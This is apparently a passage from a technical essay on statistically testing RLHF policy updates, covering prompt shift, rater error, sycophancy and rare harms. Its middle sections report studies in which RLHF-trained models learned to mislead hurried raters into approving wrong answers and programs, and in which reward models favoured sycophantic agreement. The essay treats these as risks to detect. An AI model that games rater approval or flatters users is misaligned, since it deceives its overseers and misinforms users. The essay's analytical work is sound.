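Suppose a candidate wins 56% of comparisons on ordinary requests and 40% on requests for personal advice. If advice makes up 10% of prompts, the overall win rate is 54.4%. It would fall to 50% if advice rose to 37.5% of prompts. If a team reports this threshold with its verdict, whoever runs the system can watch for the share of advice prompts approaching it. The threshold is a rough estimate because only about 100 of 1,000 labels would be on advice, giving the 40% win rate a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If the true win rate on advice were 35%, the threshold would be about 29%.

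To detect a change in the mix of prompts, the team can train a simple classifier to distinguish the test prompts from last week's prompts. If the classifier does better than chance on prompts it wasn't trained on, the mix has changed, and the team can repeat the test on new prompts. The team can't detect the change in advance if the new policy causes it by changing what people ask. For example, a model that sounds sympathetic may attract more requests for advice.

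### When the preference formula is wrong

A bound on learned reward usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of preferences add up. If raters prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, then under the model they should prefer A to C 88% of the time. If they preferred A to C only 80% of the time, that would be evidence against the model, and 400 comparisons of each pair would usually be enough to detect a difference that large.

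Small errors in predicted preferences can cause much larger errors in reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* bounds this effect for the average gap between two kinds of response. If the true and predicted preference probabilities all lie between $c$ and $1-c$, and the predictions are off by $\varepsilon$ on average, the learned gap can fall short of the average log-odds by at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{c(1-c)}.$$

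With $c=0.05$ and an average error of 1 percentage point, that is 0.21, which could be larger than the improvement the team wants to certify. The team can subtract this amount from its bound or use a head-to-head test instead.

### When raters approve wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes people worse at spotting mistakes. They used models with about 7 billion parameters on two tasks with known answers. In the first, the model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for it, and raters had three minutes to judge whether the answer was right. In the second, the model wrote a program, and raters had ten minutes to test it.

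For the reading task, the team trained one model with a reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes and another with one fitted to people's judgements of such arguments. For programming, the model was rewarded when its program passed the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly written simple tests. Raters then judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether each answer came from before or after training, and they earned more for correct judgements.

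| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. If we treat these approvals as a head-to-head test and count equal verdicts as ties, the trained models have win rates of 53.0% to 57.2%. With enough labels, all three would pass. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones, so they weren't simply putting in less effort. The newer programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the raters wrote.

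Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that this happened under normal training in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found that the code cut the passages so short that, as judged by GPT-4o, about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received no passage. When they repeated the Arena version with a newer model and full passages, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

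Chandna and colleagues attribute the original failure to the missing text, but their results only partly support this. When they reintroduced the missing-text problems and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the learned reward rose. So the missing text explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but the older model or other details of the set-up must have contributed to the reward hacking. They didn't repeat the study with human raters. They also found shortened inputs in the programming task, but would be somewhat surprised if these explained most of the effect.

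*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. They say cutting long inputs is common in training software, and they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check long documents. This reasonably describes hurried raters, but it doesn't justify asking the model questions about text missing from its input.

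The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models. It matters less for a safety test, because the test has to work even if something went wrong in training. The raters in the reading task had the passage and still approved far more wrong answers after the model's training.

To detect this problem, a team can give experts unlimited time to judge a random sample of the test pairs. It can then use the experts' verdicts to correct the win rate estimated from the hurried raters' judgments, as it would for an automated judge. Even hurried raters who agree with the experts 80% of the time reduce the number of expert labels needed by only about a third.

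Asking raters to explain their choices is a weak check. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between pairs of AI responses. On four trials per person, Wu showed them the response they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. They missed the swap 91% of the time, and many defended the rejected response. The experiment shows that a fluent explanation is poor evidence of a firm preference. It doesn't show that the original choices were wrong, because the swap came after them.

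High accuracy on held-out labels isn't much reassurance either. Wu swapped the labels on a random 10% of the training pairs, and the reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Swapping the labels on the closest 30% of pairs reversed 40% of the smaller model's preferences, while swapping them on the clearest pairs reversed 23%. A new policy and its predecessor probably produce many close pairs, so a bias on those pairs could easily change which policy is judged better.

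### Shared biases and real disagreements

Raters who agree with each other may share a bias. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* used prompts in which the user hints at a wrong answer, and compared the scores public reward models gave to 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

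The paper also conjectures that this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer, since someone with a false belief may prefer a response that agrees with it. The paper doesn't test this, but if it's true, thumbs-up clicks in ChatGPT and votes on Chatbot Arena are especially prone to the bias. A team can reduce the risk by using independent raters and adding prompts that contain known false beliefs to its tests.

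Another option is to correct the reward by penalizing responses that agree with a false belief. Suppose the starting model agrees 30% of the time, and training doubles the weight of agreeing responses relative to corrections, which raises the rate to $0.6/1.3\approx46\%$. A penalty just large enough to cancel the doubling brings the rate back to 30%. The paper proves that, among all policies that don't increase agreement, this one stays closest to the result of uncorrected training. But the penalty needs a reliable detector of agreement, and training may exploit the detector's mistakes.

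Raters may also disagree because they want different things. To check, a team can show one rater the same pairs twice, a few weeks apart, and show them once to another rater. If raters agree with themselves 85% of the time but with each other only 65%, carelessness can't explain all the disagreement. The team then needs separate tests for each group of raters. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review that found most major RLHF papers give no figures for agreement between raters, so readers often can't tell whether disagreement is a problem.

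*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests another possibility, that labels shift because the rater's state changes, rather than varying randomly around a fixed preference. Repeating some pairs at different points in a session would help detect this. If answers drift, shorter sessions and a random order of pairs should reduce the effect.

### Rare disasters and slow effects

Suppose a new policy improves reward by 0.2 on almost every response, but one response in 10,000 causes a disaster with a reward of −5,000. The disasters reduce the average by 0.5, so the new policy is worse. A test on 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of including no disasters. If one occurs, a head-to-head test counts it as a single loss. A learned cost may not help, since Li and colleagues found that Bradley–Terry cost models underestimate long tails.

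The ordinary test doesn't detect this problem, so the team has to look for it elsewhere, such as in user complaints or deliberate attempts to provoke harm. It also needs a separate limit on how often severe harm occurs. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 responses with no severe harm. If it knows that such harm can occur only in the 1% of conversations about a medical crisis, 299 such responses from those conversations are enough. But this works only if the team is right about where the harm occurs. OpenAI's release-blocking safety tests in 2025 focused mostly on malicious users, so they would probably have missed harm from a model that was too agreeable to ordinary users.

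Comparisons of single responses can't detect harm that builds up over weeks, such as growing dependence on a model's approval. Measuring that harm requires assigning each person to one policy for the whole period and comparing outcomes at the end, so each person provides one independent result. If 70% of people on the old policy are doing well after a month, and 72% on the new one, showing that the new policy is better at $\delta=0.05$ with an 80% chance of success takes about 6,400 people on each policy. With single-response comparisons, it takes 612 labels if the new policy's win rate is 55%.

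Such a trial also exposes people to the policy before anyone knows whether it's safe. A small early phase limits the number of people at risk, but volunteers may differ from other users. Even long-term satisfaction can be the wrong measure, since someone who has come to depend on flattery may be satisfied.

### What it costs to allow for bad labels

Robust methods assume that at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the data is bad, and protect against the worst that this share could do. Unlike random flips, which only shrink the candidate's lead, these bad labels might all favour the candidate. A true win rate $W$ could then appear as $(1-\varepsilon)W+\varepsilon$. To be sure that $W$ is at least one half, the team has to require a lower bound of

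$$\frac12+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}.$$

The table gives the labels needed for an 80% chance of passing at $\delta=0.05$ when all the labels are in fact good.

| Bad labels allowed for | Bound required | Labels at a 55% win rate | Labels at a 60% win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 612 | 148 |
| 2% | 51% | 956 | 183 |
| 5% | 52.5% | 2,448 | 264 |
| 10% | 55% | No number is enough | 594 |

So a team that allows for 10% bad labels rejects almost every improvement with a win rate of 55% or less. Even that allowance would have been too small in the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, where approvals alone implied a win rate of 57.2% but correctness hardly improved.

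The same reasoning works for prompts. Suppose 5% of the prompts in use will be of a new kind, and the candidate might lose on every one of them. It then needs a win rate of at least $0.5/0.95\approx52.6\%$ on the tested kinds, and a candidate that wins 55% needs about 2,730 labels to show this. If the team can assume that the candidate wins at least 30% of the new comparisons, the number drops to about 980. In either case, the test data can't confirm the limit on how much the prompts will change, so the team has to judge it.

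Robust training also has limits. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies data with recorded rewards when someone may have altered a share $\varepsilon$ of them. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) extends this approach to preference labels. If the data cover all behaviour well, the part of the loss caused by bad data grows almost in proportion to $\varepsilon$. Under a weaker coverage condition, it grows as $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so 1% bad data gives a factor of 0.32 instead of roughly 0.01, ignoring constants. Halving that factor would require one-sixteenth as much bad data. These bounds limit how far the learned policy can fall short of a good policy, so a team would still need to compare it with the baseline separately.

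### Whether naming the assumptions helps

Defenders of explicit guarantees can reply that ordinary training depends on many of the same unstated assumptions, while a guarantee at least makes them explicit for people to check. The comparison is fair, because an untested policy can also suffer from misled raters or changed prompts, and it has no protection against an unlucky sample.

A guarantee is stated with only the assumptions its proof needs. HC-RLHF bounds only the learned cost, so Chittepu and colleagues don't have to assume that this cost tracks actual harm. Someone who hears only that the method rarely returns an unsafe model would miss that assumption, which is the most important one for actual safety.

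Developers also need to test for the risks they identify. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the April update, but none of its release tests measured it. A formal 95% guarantee that users preferred the update might have made it even easier to overrule the testers who felt something was off.

A team can avoid this by letting testers veto a candidate that has passed. A veto only keeps the baseline in place, so it can't increase the probability of adopting a worse policy, though it will sometimes block a real improvement. The team can't let testers approve a candidate that has failed, because then the limit of $\delta$ would no longer hold.
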